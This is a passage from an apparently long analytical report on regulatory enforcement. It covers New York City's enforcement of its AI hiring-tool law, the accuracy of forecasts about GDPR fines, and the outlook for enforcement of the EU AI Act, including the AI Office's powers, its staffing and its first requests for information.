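The auditors also rechecked 32 companies with published audits that DCWP had already reviewed. DCWP had found one problem. The auditors found at least 17 potential violations, including problems with the independence of the company's auditor, the data used and the way the employer had posted the results. One company may account for several of these, but if most of them were real, DCWP missed about nine in ten.

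All 32 companies that DCWP checked came from lists of employers with published audits, which Cornell researchers and the American Civil Liberties Union had compiled. These companies had therefore at least tried to comply. An employer that used a covered tool but published no audit would not have been on either list.

#### Could DCWP have looked for breaches itself?

*Null Compliance* says that the law gives DCWP no proactive powers of investigation. According to Timko and Schmidt's account of the audit, the law allows proactive enforcement but DCWP rarely used it. The law's text supports the audit's view more, because it lets the city's lawyers bring any appropriate action to correct a violation without a prior complaint. The law contains no special power to inspect hiring software, but the commissioner can issue subpoenas, according to WilmerHale's *Don’t Try This in New York City* (2026).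 Relying on complaints was therefore largely DCWP's choice, and a new commissioner could change it without changing the law.

DCWP told the auditors that it saw no evidence of widespread non-compliance and that it relied mainly on complaints because its resources were limited. It accepted ten of the 13 recommendations in full and one in part, including better routing of complaints and closer reviews of published audits. It declined to study why it received so few complaints, to set up a process for finding violations without them, or to commit to fully investigating every potential violation the auditors had found.

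### What changed in 2026

Zohran Mamdani became mayor on 1 January 2026 and appointed Sam Levine to run DCWP. Levine led consumer protection at the Federal Trade Commission under President Biden. WilmerHale reports that the mayor has since increased the agency's budget and staff, and that DCWP has opened a Research and Analytics Division.

DCWP soon produced large results under its other laws:

- By March it had secured more than $8.5 million for workers, including nearly $5 million for delivery workers, according to New York City's *Mamdani Administration Secures Nearly $2M in Restitution* (2026).
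- It won a judgment of more than $2.2 million in penalties and nearly $1 million in repayments against an employment agency that had charged job seekers illegal fees, according to Gibson Dunn's *New York City DCWP Adopts Aggressive Enforcement Posture Under New Leadership* (2026).
- The new research division helped recover $131.5 million from the delivery company DoorDash, according to Law360's *NYC Data Chief On $131M DoorDash Wage Deal, New Division*.

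Local Law 144 has had a smaller place in the new programme. Levine's speech at a law symposium in April, published as *Remarks at the California Law Review Spring 2026 Symposium*, focused on companies that use personal data to set prices and wages. In the autumn, Levine set out an AI strategy that stressed enforcing existing laws, according to The Chief's *As AI threatens workers, NYC moves towards regulation and protections* (2026). Those laws would include Local Law 144, and in November WilmerHale advised companies to list the hiring tools they use. But that advice is a law firm's warning about possible enforcement, and in August two employment lawyers, Cunningham and Witt (2026), were still describing the enforcement gaps.

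DCWP may have issued a penalty without announcing it. Penalties can be as low as a few hundred dollars, and small GDPR fines often go unreported. But DCWP now publicises its cases so much that it would probably announce its first fine under a well-known AI law.

#### Did the city amend the rules?

The city does not appear to have amended the law's rules in 2026, despite claims that it did. The city's rules website, under *Automated Employment Decision Tools (Updated)*, shows only the version that took effect on 5 July 2023. In August 2026, DCWP's main page on the law, *Automated Employment Decision Tools (AEDT)*, still referred employers to the 2021 law and the 2023 version of the rules.

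The confusion may come from other measures on similar subjects. New York City Council's *Local Law 25 of 2026* (2026) uses Local Law 144's definition of a hiring tool, but only orders a study of how such tools affect the city's own employees. Illinois added AI rules to its employment law, effective 1 January 2026, and lawyers often discuss these alongside New York's. In May, a Council member proposed an AI oversight office within DCWP with its own complaint portal, Hoodline (2026) reported. None of these changes what employers must do under Local Law 144.

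### What a forecaster could have seen in July 2023

Eight of the laws in the earlier comparison became enforceable before 2023. All eight had led to a penalty by 6 July 2023, the day after enforcement began in New York, and only two had taken more than two years to do so. A forecaster using that base rate would have put the chance of two years without a penalty in New York at about 25%, and would have had good reason to raise that estimate because of the signals.

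| Signal | What was visible by July 2023 | Did it point to silence? |
|---|---|---|
| Scope of the law | Employers could avoid it by giving another factor more weight | Strongly |
| Who may bring a case | No new right to sue, and candidates seldom know that a tool has assessed them | Strongly |
| Staff and budget | A new duty for an agency without AI expertise | Strongly |
| Statements | Seminars and guidance, no announced targets | Weakly |
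| Timetable | Two delays, from January to April and then to July 2023 | Weakly |
| Penalty cap | $1,500 for each violation | Weakly |
| Political support | The mayor did not sign the law | Hardly at all |

A low cap on fines predicts small ones rather than none. Slovakia, for example, has issued hundreds of small GDPR fines. The American regulator of children's websites also began with seminars and guidance, yet it obtained its first penalties within a year. New York's delays in enforcing its law were short, and the first came after a large number of public comments, according to Crowell & Moring's *NYC Delays Enforcement of Automated Employment Decision Tools Law*.

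The missing signature means less than it seems to, because a New York City bill becomes law if the mayor does nothing for thirty days. The mayor had also helped this bill through with a message of necessity, which lets the Council vote without the usual waiting period.

The shortage of resources is the signal that depends most on hindsight. In *Testimony of Commissioner Vilda Vera Mayuga* (2025), the commissioner said that DCWP was not an expert in AI or discrimination and that the previous administration, under which the law passed in 2021, had provided no new resources for it. She said this two years after enforcement began, although a forecaster could have asked about the budget in 2023. Her explanation also omits that her own administration had been in office for more than three years and could have added the money.

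A lack of resources does not fully explain DCWP's enforcement record either. The auditors found that when DCWP reviewed the 32 companies, it did not use its formal workbook for investigations or consult the city's technology office, though both were available. It also did not need AI expertise to check whether a careers page contained an audit summary.

Canada's anti-spam law helps to separate the other two strong signals. Like New York's law, it lacked a working right to sue and drew on public complaints, but its first penalty came after eight months. Unlike spam, a breach of New York's law is hard to see, and employers decide in private whether the law applies to them. That combination was probably the best early warning, and a forecaster could have found it in the rules and the guide to complaints before enforcement began.

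### Do leadership and money make the difference?

DCWP's leadership and resources changed while the law's text stayed the same, which resembles a natural experiment. The changes came almost together, within weeks or months of a critical audit, so if a first penalty comes in 2027, it will be hard to tell which change led to it.

The audit alone might have had some effect. In 2019 the New York City Comptroller, a different office from the state's, criticised how the same agency enforced the city's sick leave law. A follow-up audit found that the agency had improved how it handled complaints, investigations and payments. But workers know when they are refused sick leave, so better handling of complaints was likely to help more there than it would under Local Law 144.

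So far, with new leadership and more money, DCWP has brought large cases under its other laws but has imposed no known penalty under this one. Eleven months is a short time for a complex investigation, and an energetic commissioner with limited staff also has good reason to pursue wages first. DCWP's announcements emphasise money returned to workers, and Local Law 144 returns none. The DoorDash recovery alone is about 240 times the maximum penalty for using one unaudited tool every day for a year.

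DCWP's next steps could help show which factor matters most. If it starts searching careers pages without waiting for complaints, leadership is the more likely cause, since these searches require few resources and the previous management refused to do them. Cases that depend on the new division's analysis of hiring data would suggest that a lack of resources was the cause. But if DCWP demands records from many employers and finds that most have kept their tools outside the definition, the text will be the main obstacle, and only a change to the rules or the law would remove it.

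## How accurate were the forecasts made by lawyers and consultants?

Most numerical forecasts of GDPR fines were far too high, in one prominent case by a factor of about 450. Lawyers and scholars who expected regulators to start slowly were more accurate, but the first very large fines came sooner than some of them thought possible.

### Forecasts in pounds and euros

In the two years before the GDPR took effect, consultants and technology companies published large estimates of what it would cost businesses:

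- The PCI Security Standards Council, which sets security rules for card payments, warned that British businesses could face up to £122 billion in penalties, The Paypers (2016) reported.
- Oliver Wyman's *FTSE 100 Companies Could Face Up to £5 Billion a Year* (2017) concerned the hundred largest companies on the London Stock Exchange. Oliver Wyman is a management consultancy.
- NCC Group, a cyber security company, calculated that the fines the ICO issued in 2016 would have been £69 million under the GDPR instead of £880,500, according to Decision Marketing's *ICO's 2016 fines would rocket to £69m under GDPR* (2017).
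- Alchemetrics, a marketing data company, raised a later year's fines from £3.5 million to more than £150 million, according to Decision Marketing's *GDPR countdown fuels warning of 4,500% rise in fines* (2017).
- Consult Hyperion (2017), a consultancy, forecast €4.7 billion in fines on European financial institutions over the first three years. AllClear ID, which sells help with data breaches, commissioned the work.

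The table compares these figures with the fines that followed. British GDPR fines totalled about £85 million from May 2018 to January 2026, or £11 million a year. This total is the £72 million counted earlier plus the fines against Clearview AI, Interserve and Ticketmaster. Linklaters puts the Ticketmaster fine at £1.25 million.

| Forecast | Published | Method | Outcome | Forecast divided by outcome |
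|---|---|---|---|---|
| PCI Council: up to £122 billion a year | October 2016 | Maximum fine for every business with a breach | £11 million a year | About 11,000 |
| Oliver Wyman: up to £5 billion a year | May 2017 | 4% of turnover for every FTSE 100 company with a known breach | £11 million a year | About 450 |
| Alchemetrics: over £150 million a year | May 2017 | Old fines recalculated with the new maximum | £11 million a year | About 14 |
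| NCC Group: £69 million a year | Spring 2017 | Old fines scaled up to the new maximum | £11 million a year | About 6 |
| Consult Hyperion: €4.7 billion in three years | June 2017 | Expected breaches multiplied by an average fine | Under €29 million | More than 160 |

The £11 million covers every organisation the ICO fined, and among the largest fines, only the one against British Airways was against a FTSE 100 group. Oliver Wyman also had other European regulators in mind, and some of those have fined FTSE 100 companies, the largest example being Germany's €45 million fine against Vodafone in 2025. These two differences roughly cancel out, so a factor of 450 is a fair estimate of the error.

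British fines also vary widely from year to year. They came to £39.65 million in 2020, £1.1 million in 2024 and £19.6 million in 2025, according to Decision Marketing. NCC Group's figure was less than twice the total for 2020 but 63 times the total for 2024. Oliver Wyman's was at least 125 times the total for any year.

### Is "could face" a forecast?

Strictly speaking, several of these claims can't be wrong. Oliver Wyman wrote that companies could face fines of "up to" £5 billion if they did not comply, which would remain true even if regulators never fined anyone. NCC Group described what past fines would have been under a different law. For such claims, the ratio in the table measures how far the number would have misled a reader who took it as an estimate, which the headlines encouraged.

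Consult Hyperion's claim, by contrast, was a forecast. Finextra's *EU banks could face fines totalling €4.7 billion* reported it in conditional terms, but the consultancy estimated how many breaches would happen and what the average fine would be. It also called the total conservative, implying that it expected the true figure to be higher.

GCI, an IT provider, predicted that regulators were "likely to apply the maximum fine" for serious breaches, according to Comms Business. None of the large GDPR fines examined earlier reached half of the maximum.

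Alchemetrics based its headline figure on the maximum fine of 4% of turnover, but its managing director said that the ICO was unlikely to impose fines that large and that many recent penalties had been below 0.01%.

### Treating the maximum as the expected fine

A company's expected annual fine is the legal maximum multiplied by the chance of a breach, the chance that the regulator fines the company for it, and the share of the maximum that the regulator imposes. Oliver Wyman looked at companies that had suffered a breach in the previous five years and assumed that the regulator would impose the maximum fine for every breach.

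Better estimates of the size and likelihood of fines were available before the GDPR took effect. Quocirca, a research company, studied 87 fines that the ICO had issued over two years. The average was £84,000, or 17% of the old £500,000 maximum, according to Decision Marketing's *ICO action analysis reveals reticence to issue huge fines*. Only 18 of the fines were for data leaks, so 0.46% of the 3,902 leaks led to a fine.

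The next table applies these rates to an imaginary company with a turnover of £10 billion. The 8% chance of a breach is Consult Hyperion's estimate for a large bank.

| Step | Value | Result |
|---|---|---|
| Legal maximum | 4% of turnover | £400 million |
| Chance of a breach in a year | 8% | £32 million |
| Chance of a fine after a breach | 0.46% | £147,000 |
| Share of the maximum imposed | 17% | £25,000 |

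The last figure is probably too low for a company this large, because regulators pay more attention to breaches that affect millions of people. If the chance of a fine after a breach were 10%, the expected fine would be about £540,000 a year, which is still less than 1/700 of the maximum.

Oliver Wyman's method overstates the amount even when a company is fined. British Airways had to pay £20 million, but its legal maximum was about £490 million, roughly 25 times as much. The rest of the error came from companies that had breaches and paid nothing.

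The PCI Council's calculation was the most extreme. It applied the maximum fines to the 90% of large organisations and 74% of smaller ones that reported a security breach in a survey, according to Infosecurity Magazine's *PCI SSC*. The Council put the equivalent penalties for 2015, under the old law, at £1.4 billion. The ICO's actual fines that year came to about £1 million by NCC Group's count. Comparing the two figures would have shown that the method gave a total about 1,400 times too high for a year that had already ended.

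Quocirca concluded that companies that took care of their data "should not be losing too much sleep" if the ICO used its new powers as it had used the old ones. This forecast was largely accurate. The ICO fined 0.1% of the breaches reported to it in 2020/21, a smaller share than Quocirca had found, and the British Airways fine was about 4% of the maximum. A practitioner quoted in ITPro's *Don't panic over GDPR* also reasoned from the ICO's cautious record.

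### Where Consult Hyperion's estimate went wrong

Consult Hyperion's method was more careful than Oliver Wyman's because it estimated the number of future breaches and used the GDPR's lower tier of fines. It also divided banks into three groups by size.

| Group | Banks | Breaches a year | Average fine | Fines a year |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Tier 1 | 32 | 2.6 | €260 million | €666 million |
| Tier 2 | 75 | 6 | €48 million | €288 million |
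| Tier 3 | 5,000 | 120 | €5 million | €600 million |
| Total | 5,107 | 129 | €12 million | €1,554 million |

Three such years come to €4.66 billion. The forecast period ended in May 2021, but the nearest published total for the sector runs to March 2022. *Analysis of Fines under GDPR and Their Future* (Mrežar, 2023), citing the CMS tracker, puts that total at €29.19 million. It includes nine extra months and also covers insurers and consulting firms, so the true error is larger than the one shown here.

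| | Forecast for three years | Recorded by March 2022 | Ratio |
|---|---|---|---|
| Number of fines | 384 | 108 | 3.6 |
| Average fine | €12.1 million | €270,000 | 45 |
| Total | €4.66 billion | €29.19 million | 160 |

The forecasts were wrong mainly about the size of the fines. Spain's authority imposed the largest fine in the sector, €6 million, on CaixaBank in January 2021. Consult Hyperion had expected fines averaging €260 million for the biggest banks.

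Consult Hyperion's forecast of the number of fines was less accurate than it looks, because only 29 of the 108 fines were for poor security, the kind of failure it had in mind. The most common reason, accounting for 43 fines, was using data without a legal basis, mostly by sending advertising without consent. CaixaBank was fined mainly for sharing customers' data within its corporate group without valid consent, and no hacker was involved.

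Consult Hyperion probably expected too few breaches. Organisations across Europe reported more than 160,000 by January 2020, according to ITPro's *Data protection fines hit £100m during first 18 months of GDPR* (2020). If 1% of those came from financial companies, that would be 1,600 in 20 months, four times the forecast for three years. The firm's mistake was to assume that every breach would lead to a fine. Multiplying its €4.66 billion forecast by Quocirca's 0.46% gives about €21 million, which is close to the recorded total. The match is partly luck, because the forecast assumed too few breaches and fines that were too large, and these errors offset each other.

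CMS's *GDPR Enforcement in Finance, Insurance and Consulting* (2026) reports that total fines in the sector had reached €87.59 million by 2026, up €20.73 million in the latest year. At that rate, the total would take about 220 more years to reach the sum that Consult Hyperion forecast within three years.

GDPR fines across all sectors totaled about €262 million by March 2021, according to CMS figures that Mrežar reports. Consult Hyperion had forecast 18 times that amount for financial companies alone.

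### Scaling up old fines

NCC Group seems to have scaled each fine to stay at the same share of the legal limit. TalkTalk, a telecoms company, had paid £400,000, or 80% of the old limit. Its new limit was 4% of its turnover, and 80% of that came to nearly £60 million. Pharmacy2U, an online pharmacy, had paid £130,000, or 26% of the old limit. Its estimated fine of £4.4 million is about 26% of its new limit of €20 million.

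Pharmacy2U's result shows the weakness of scaling fines by a fixed cap, which ignores what a company can pay. Decision Marketing noted that the scaled fine might have put the company out of business. Britain's first GDPR fine, against another pharmacy business, Doorstep Dispensaree, ended at £92,000. That was less than Pharmacy2U had paid under the old law, though the two breaches were different.

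Alchemetrics made another error by including penalties for nuisance calls and spam in its £3.5 million figure. Those penalties came under separate rules, and the GDPR did not raise their maximum. In Quocirca's sample, they made up 48 of the 87 fines.

Denham called scaled-up predictions of this kind "nonsense", Pinsent Masons reported. But in July 2019 the ICO sent British Airways and Marriott notices proposing fines that totalled £282.6 million, four times the £69 million that NCC Group had calculated for a whole year. NCC Group's figure therefore looked too low until October 2020, when the final fines made it look too high.

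### Did commercial interest inflate the figures?

Commercial interest probably influenced the forecasts to some extent. AllClear ID's chief executive used the release about the €4.7 billion to warn that institutions which had not invested in preparing their response would face the most serious fines, and his company sold that preparation. NCC Group sold security advice, and the PCI Council promoted its own security standard. In *GDPR is an evolution in data protection, not a burdensome revolution* (2017), the ICO said that some of the scaremongering "seems commercially driven".

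But law firms sold GDPR advice too, and some of their lawyers made modest predictions. The ICO also had an interest in calming companies whose cooperation it needed. The choice of method explains more of the error than motive does, though a company with something to sell is more likely to choose the method that gives the largest figure. Journalists are also more likely to report the largest figure, so Quocirca's 17% was unlikely to be reported as widely as the £122 billion.

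### Lawyers and scholars on how soon fines would come

Lawyers usually predicted what regulators would do and when, and seldom gave a total. The forecasts compared here are the following:

- Gershlick (2017), in *Predictions 2018*, made what he called a "boring prediction". Fines would rise, but the ICO would be slow to issue the really huge ones that people feared, particularly against organisations that had tried to comply and slipped up. He was a partner at a British law firm.
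- Hoofnagle and his co-authors, in *The European Union general data protection regulation*, thought that it might take decades to build up the cases needed for fines of nine figures or more.
- Massey and Machin (2019), of the law firm Ropes & Gray, expected fines of up to €10 million to become commonplace within 12 months.
- Cooley (2019), another law firm, expected companies to have a far better idea of the true scale of fines by the end of that summer.
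- DLA Piper predicted in January 2020 that regulators would impose more multi-million euro fines over the coming year.

| Forecast | Published | Method | Outcome | Score |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gershlick | December 2017 | Judgement of how the regulator behaves | First fine above the old maximum after 29 months | Right, but gave no number |
| Hoofnagle and co-authors | Early 2019 | Proportionality rule, American experience | First nine-figure fine after 38 months | At least 6 times too slow |
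| Massey and Machin | February 2019 | Reading a trend from the Google fine | About half a dozen fines above €1 million in a year | Depends on the meaning of "commonplace" |
| Cooley | May 2019 | Regulators' own statements | First large British fines after 17 months, first large Irish one after 28 | 4 to 7 times too early |
| DLA Piper | January 2020 | Rising fines and open cases | €158.5 million in the next year | Right, but gave no amount |

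The lags for Gershlick and for Hoofnagle and his co-authors are counted from the start of the GDPR. Those for Cooley are counted from its article, which allowed about four months.

Gershlick's forecast came closest among those made before the GDPR took effect. It is also the hardest to prove wrong, because he did not define "slow" or "really huge". If the ICO had imposed the £183 million fine it proposed for British Airways 14 months after the GDPR took effect, readers would have disagreed about whether that was slow.

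Hoofnagle and his co-authors reasoned from the GDPR's proportionality rule and from the restraint of American courts. But Luxembourg fined Amazon €746 million in July 2021, and Ireland fined WhatsApp €225 million that September, after other authorities objected to its proposal for a much smaller fine. The paper described how authorities would work together, but only as a reason to expect more investigations, not larger fines.

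The same paper predicted that having to report breaches would be the main form of "punishment" under the GDPR. This was right by number, since companies filed 443 reports a day in 2025, about 75 for every fine that authorities imposed. The paper also expected reporting to hurt companies more than fines would, which is harder to measure.

#### Forecasts for 2019 and 2020

Massey and Machin said that France's €50 million fine against Google might not be matched for some time, and no regulator matched it for 30 months. They also expected Germany, Ireland, Italy and the United Kingdom to follow France's example. Germany and Italy issued fines of several million euros within the year, the UK's ICO issued notices of large proposed fines and one small fine, and Ireland issued nothing.

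The accuracy of their forecast that fines of up to €10 million would be commonplace depends on what it meant. If it meant fines of any size up to that amount, it was true but uninformative, since Mrežar counts 143 published fines in 2019, nearly all of them below €10 million. If it meant fines in the millions, about half a dozen in a year is not commonplace.

They also expected the largest fines of 2019 to be for poor security. The two largest that regulators imposed after the article appeared were €18 million against Austria's postal service, for compiling data on people's likely political views, and €14.5 million against the German property company Deutsche Wohnen, for keeping tenants' data too long. The third largest, €9.55 million against a German telecoms company, was for poor security. The prediction was right if the British notices count as fines.

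Cooley relied on statements by two regulators in early May 2019. Denham said the ICO had a couple of very large cases in the pipeline, and the notices to British Airways and Marriott followed in July. Helen Dixon, the Irish commissioner, told a US Senate committee that substantial fines would come in the following months. Ireland issued its first GDPR fine a year later, for €75,000, against a public agency. Warnings of imminent cases are usually a good guide, but Dixon's cases still had to pass through the other European authorities, while Denham's notices needed nobody else's agreement.

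Cooley was right to advise companies not to treat fines from the first nine months as a guide to the future. Those fines came to about €56 million, of which Google's made up €50 million. DLA Piper had counted €114 million in fines by January 2020. Authorities imposed €158.5 million over the next 12 months, 39% more than in the previous 20, according to Verdict. The monthly rate more than doubled, as DLA Piper's forecast implied.

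### Two fines that changed the total

The cautious forecasters were right about ordinary cases, but a few large fines make up most of the total. GDPR fines rose sevenfold in 2021, to €1.1 billion, and CPO Magazine reports that most of this came from fines against Amazon and WhatsApp. Without those two, the total would have been about €130 million, slightly less than the year before.

A forecaster who expected 2021 to resemble 2020 would have been right about nearly every company in Europe but would have underestimated the total value of fines by a factor of seven. The consultants made the opposite mistake by assuming that many companies would be fined the maximum. Both would have avoided these errors by separately forecasting the number of fines, the typical fine and the chance of at least one very large fine.

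The Amazon fine also shows that a forecast's score can change years later. A Luxembourg court set the fine aside on 12 March 2026, according to CMS's *GDPR Enforcement in Industry & Commerce* (2026). The prediction that such fines might take decades was still wrong, because the WhatsApp fine came less than two months after Amazon's.

### How well lawyers predict in general

Research on lawyers' predictions mostly concerns court cases, where outcomes are easier to check. Goodman-Delahunty, Granhag and colleagues (2010), in *Insightful or Wishful*, asked 481 American lawyers with a case heading for trial what minimum result they hoped to achieve and how confident they were of achieving it. When the cases ended, 44% had fallen short of that minimum, 32% had matched it and 24% had done better.

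The lawyers were overconfident on the whole, meaning they were right less often than their confidence implied. Experienced lawyers were no better than new ones at matching their confidence to their accuracy. Requiring some of the participants to write down reasons why they might fail didn't help.

Lawyers are prone to wishful thinking about their own cases, but their forecasts about regulators probably have a different bias. If a law firm wrongly predicts strict enforcement, its clients do some unnecessary compliance work, whereas if it wrongly predicts leniency, they may be fined and the firm may lose their business. Firms therefore have a reason to err on the side of warning clients, which fits the 2019 predictions better than Gershlick's.

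*The Supreme Court Forecasting Project* (Ruger, Kim and colleagues, 2004) compared how well legal experts and a simple statistical model predicted the US Supreme Court's decisions in its 2002 term, before the Court announced them. The model used only six facts about each case, such as which lower court it came from and what kind of party had appealed. It predicted 75% of the outcomes correctly, while the experts predicted 59%. The Court reverses most of the decisions it agrees to review, so predicting a reversal every time would probably have beaten the experts too.

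The model was better than the experts at predicting which side would win, but only about as good at predicting individual judges' votes. The few practising appellate lawyers on the panel did much better than the professors. The court also suited a model unusually well, because the same nine judges had sat together for eight years. A regulator enforcing a new law has no such record, though Quocirca's simple rates from the old law were still more accurate than the consultants' calculations.

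Errors can also differ greatly in cost. Kiser, Asher and McShane (2008), in *Let's Not Make a Deal*, studied 2,054 cases, mostly from California, in which the parties rejected a settlement and went to trial. Plaintiffs did no better at trial than the other side's offer in 61% of cases, and defendants in 24%. But the average mistake cost a plaintiff about $43,000 and a defendant about $1.1 million. A company that judges its lawyers, or its predictions about fines, only by how often they are right would miss how much the errors cost.

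### Forecasts about newer laws

Scored forecasts about platform, crypto and AI laws are scarce. The clearest failure concerns the EU AI Act. The research company Forrester predicted in *Predictions 2025* that a provider of a general-purpose AI model would receive the first fine under the Act between August and December 2025. It gave no probability, and its summary of the predictions said that the EU "will fine" a generative AI provider.

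The providers' duties began in August 2025, but the EU AI Office could not formally enforce them until 2 August 2026, as Lawfare's *How Much Power Does the EU AI Office Actually Have?* (2026) explains. Quartz (2026) reported the new powers, including fines, when they began. The earliest possible fine for breaking those duties was therefore seven months after Forrester's prediction period ended. A national authority could in theory have fined a provider earlier for a practice that the Act bans outright, but Forrester's argument concerned the duties on general-purpose models. The Act's timetable already ruled out a fine for breaking those duties within the period when Forrester published its prediction.

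Prediction platforms at least require a definite question and a probability. On Metaculus, where users submit forecasts and are scored on them, skmmcj (2025) asked whether the EU would impose a DMA fine in the last quarter of 2025. It did not, although the Commission fined X €120 million under the DSA on 5 December. If the question had been more loosely about fines on big technology companies, the answer would have been yes.

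Forecasters on Metaculus also predicted the largest GDPR fine before 2031. The middle forecast was €2.62 billion and the range was €1.65 billion to €5.19 billion, so even the low end was above the current record of €1.2 billion. Only five people had answered, and the question can't be scored for years unless there is a fine above that range sooner.

In one snapshot, Manifold's market *Will the EU AI Act lead to an enforcement action* gave a 63% chance of an enforcement action in 2026 against providers of the most powerful AI models. Manifold's users trade mainly with play money, and this market had attracted little of it. The market counts a formal request for information as an enforcement action, as well as investigations, fines and binding orders, so a trader could reasonably give it 63% while thinking a fine in 2026 very unlikely.

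## What do the same signals say about today's AI laws?

As of December 2026, the signals suggest early cases under the EU AI Act against a few large AI companies, and little enforcement of most of the Act before 2028. The main American state laws and South Korea's law have low maximum fines, include warning periods, or have not yet taken effect. Regulators have so far penalised AI companies mainly under older privacy and consumer protection laws, so a forecast about a single AI law can miss most of the enforcement these companies face.

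### Which parts of the EU AI Act officials can enforce

The EU AI Act became law in August 2024, but its duties start in stages, with different enforcers and caps.

| Duties | Main enforcer | Enforceable from | Cap, whichever is higher |
|---|---|---|---|
| Rules for providers of general-purpose AI models | AI Office | 2 August 2026 | 3% of turnover or €15 million |
| Answering the AI Office's requests for information or access | AI Office | 2 August 2026 | 3% or €15 million |
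| Banned practices, such as unfairly scoring people | National authorities, and the AI Office for some systems | August 2025 nationally, August 2026 for the AI Office | 7% or €35 million |
| Telling people that they are dealing with AI | National authorities, and the AI Office for some systems | 2 August 2026 | 3% or €15 million |
| Stand-alone high-risk systems, such as hiring software | Mostly national authorities | 2 December 2027 | 3% or €15 million |
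| High-risk AI inside regulated products, such as medical devices | Mostly national authorities | 2 August 2028 | 3% or €15 million |

The European Commission's *Commission starts enforcing AI Act rules and new transparency requirements* (2026) explains how the Commission's AI Office and national authorities divide supervision. The AI Office supervises a chatbot if the same company built its underlying model, and any AI system inside the largest platforms and search engines. National authorities supervise nearly everything else.

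For a forecaster, the Act is effectively two laws. One enforcer oversees the rules for general-purpose models, which cover a few dozen companies, while the high-risk rules depend on authorities in 27 countries and cover employers, banks, schools and hospitals.

#### High-risk duties start later than planned

EU legislators postponed the high-risk duties through an amendment that, according to the National Law Review, took effect on 27 July 2026, six days before the duties for stand-alone systems were due to start. It delayed those duties by 16 months, and the duties for AI inside regulated products, originally due in August 2027, by a year. Companies had worried about a lack of technical standards and guidelines, according to the law firm Cuatrecasas' *Council of the EU approves Digital Omnibus on AI*.

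When legislators delay a law after passing it, support for it is usually weak, as with Canada's right to sue over spam. But the EU set new dates, whereas Canada suspended its right indefinitely. The same amendment gave the AI Office a larger enforcement role, according to the law firm Orrick's *EU AI Act Update* (2026). The amendment also banned AI systems that make child sexual abuse material or sexual images of people without their consent, and these bans took effect on 2 December 2026. It therefore weakened the high-risk half of the Act for now and slightly strengthened the other half.

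#### Many national authorities are not ready

Each country had to name its authorities by 2 August 2025. By March 2026, only eight of the 27 had told the Commission which body would be their single point of contact, according to the European Parliament's research service, cited in the Chinese business news outlet Yicai (高, 2026, *欧盟AI监管进入“实质执法”阶段*).

Germany's Federal Network Agency received its powers on 29 July 2026, almost a year late, according to Telecompaper's *Federal Network Agency takes central role in AI Regulation monitoring*. It now also receives complaints about breaches. Denmark's government had still not named a national supervisor as of 6 August, according to B.T.'s *EU-regler for kunstig intelligens gælder men dansk klagevej mangler* (2026).

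All the GDPR's national regulators existed before it became enforceable, yet eight of 30 had issued no fine 18 months later. The AI Act starts from a weaker position, so its first national fines will probably come from the few countries that prepared early. Authorities that already enforce the GDPR or telecoms law also have experienced investigators they can move to AI cases.

### What the AI Office can do to a model provider

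Lawfare describes three powers that the AI Office can use in sequence:

1. It can require a provider to hand over documents and information.
2. It can evaluate a model itself or through independent experts, with access to the model and, if necessary, its source code.
3. It can require the provider to reduce a risk, restrict the model or withdraw it from the EU market.

A provider can also offer commitments. If the Commission accepts them, it makes them legally binding and can close the matter without a fine. This part of the Act therefore has features of a bargaining law, as defined earlier, so a low number of fines would not prove that it had failed. A forecaster would have to count binding commitments as well.

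In the European Commission's *The Commissions’ enforcement powers related to AI Act obligations*, the AI Office also calls technical discussions with providers its "first tool of choice" and says that it may use its formal powers when those discussions are not enough.

The Commission also had to write the procedure for fines. The Future of Life Institute's *Evaluations and Proceedings Implementing Act* summarises the rules, which took effect on 10 August 2026. They cover how the Commission opens a case, how a company gets access to the file and how it replies to preliminary findings. Much the same steps took up most of the time in the Commission's first DSA and DMA cases.

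#### What the caps imply

The 3% cap exceeds €15 million only for companies with a turnover above €500 million. For a provider with a turnover of €30 billion, the cap is €900 million. Fines in earlier EU decisions ranged from about 1% to 45% of their caps. The same provider could therefore be fined about €12 million at the rate of the first DMA fines, or €405 million at the rate of the €825 million GDPR fine that Uber received in August 2026.

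The cap for a model provider also depends heavily on when the Commission makes its decision, because the cap is based on turnover in the previous financial year and the largest AI companies are growing quickly. If a provider's turnover doubled during the investigation, its cap would double too. Few older technology companies grew fast enough for the timing to matter.

A company that ignores a request for information risks a fine under the same 3% cap. *The EU can now inspect AI models, block market access* (Stan, 2026) notes that refusing a request is punishable in itself, but according to Euractiv's *L'UE demande aux développeurs d'IA de détailler leurs pratiques de sécurité*, the Commission must first send a second request. A fine for failing to reply would be the easiest to prove, like Germany's fines for faulty paperwork under NetzDG, and could come sooner than a fine for an unsafe model.

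### How many people work on enforcement?

The AI Office's staffing figures differ because they count different groups. *EU AI Act enforcement starts Sunday with a 36-person team* (Stan, 2026) counts 36 people in the unit that evaluates models. *Brussels Gains New AI Act Enforcement Powers as Autonomous AI Tests Regulators* (Soares, 2026) cites a Commission official who put the whole office at 145 staff, including 38 in the AI safety team and 34 in the regulation and compliance team. *40 of 140 staff members of European Commission’s AI Office* (Pisonero Hernández) reports that Henna Virkkunen, the Commission's vice-president for technology, told the European Parliament that the safety unit had over 40. The safety unit therefore has roughly 36 to 40 people, and the two teams closest to enforcement have about 72 in total.

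It is less clear how many more staff are coming. *Brussels responds to explosion of AI risks with a new team* (McNeil, 2026), an Associated Press report, describes 38 additional staff as if they were about to start work. Soares reports that the Commission had only proposed those posts, which depend on the EU's 2027 budget. Forkast reports a separate drive to recruit 40 contract staff, for a total of about 165. Adding 40 to 145 would make 185, so some recruits may replace departing staff, or Forkast may have started from a lower number.

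The office has grown a lot. In December 2024 it had about 85 staff, of whom about 30 worked on the Act, according to *Getting serious about AI rules* by the German MEP Voss (2024). According to a version of the argument in European Business Review, the two enforcement teams should have more than 200 people by the end of the following year. In July 2026 they had about a third of that. The think tank Pour Demain recommended at least 160 people for supervising general-purpose models by 2030, according to Lawfare.

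The EU AI Office faces obstacles besides money. Transformer's *Hiring struggles are plaguing the EU AI Office* quotes researchers who say that Europe has few AI experts, and that many of them move to the United States for higher pay or prefer cities such as London and Paris to Brussels.

Staff numbers look better relative to the number of companies. The Commission sent copyright questions to more than 30 AI companies in August, which suggests about two enforcement staff per company. In 2020, Luxembourg's privacy authority had about 15 cross-border cases per technical specialist. The AI Office probably has enough people to open a case against each of the largest providers, but testing several frontier models while defending decisions in court would strain it.

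### The first requests for information

Reports date the first formal requests to either 24 August or 1 September 2026. The earlier date is almost certainly when the AI Office sent them:

- **24 August.** Mätzler, in *Takeaways for GPAI providers from the AI Office's first requests for information*, gives this as the date of the requests. He is a lawyer whose firm represents AI providers in the EU.
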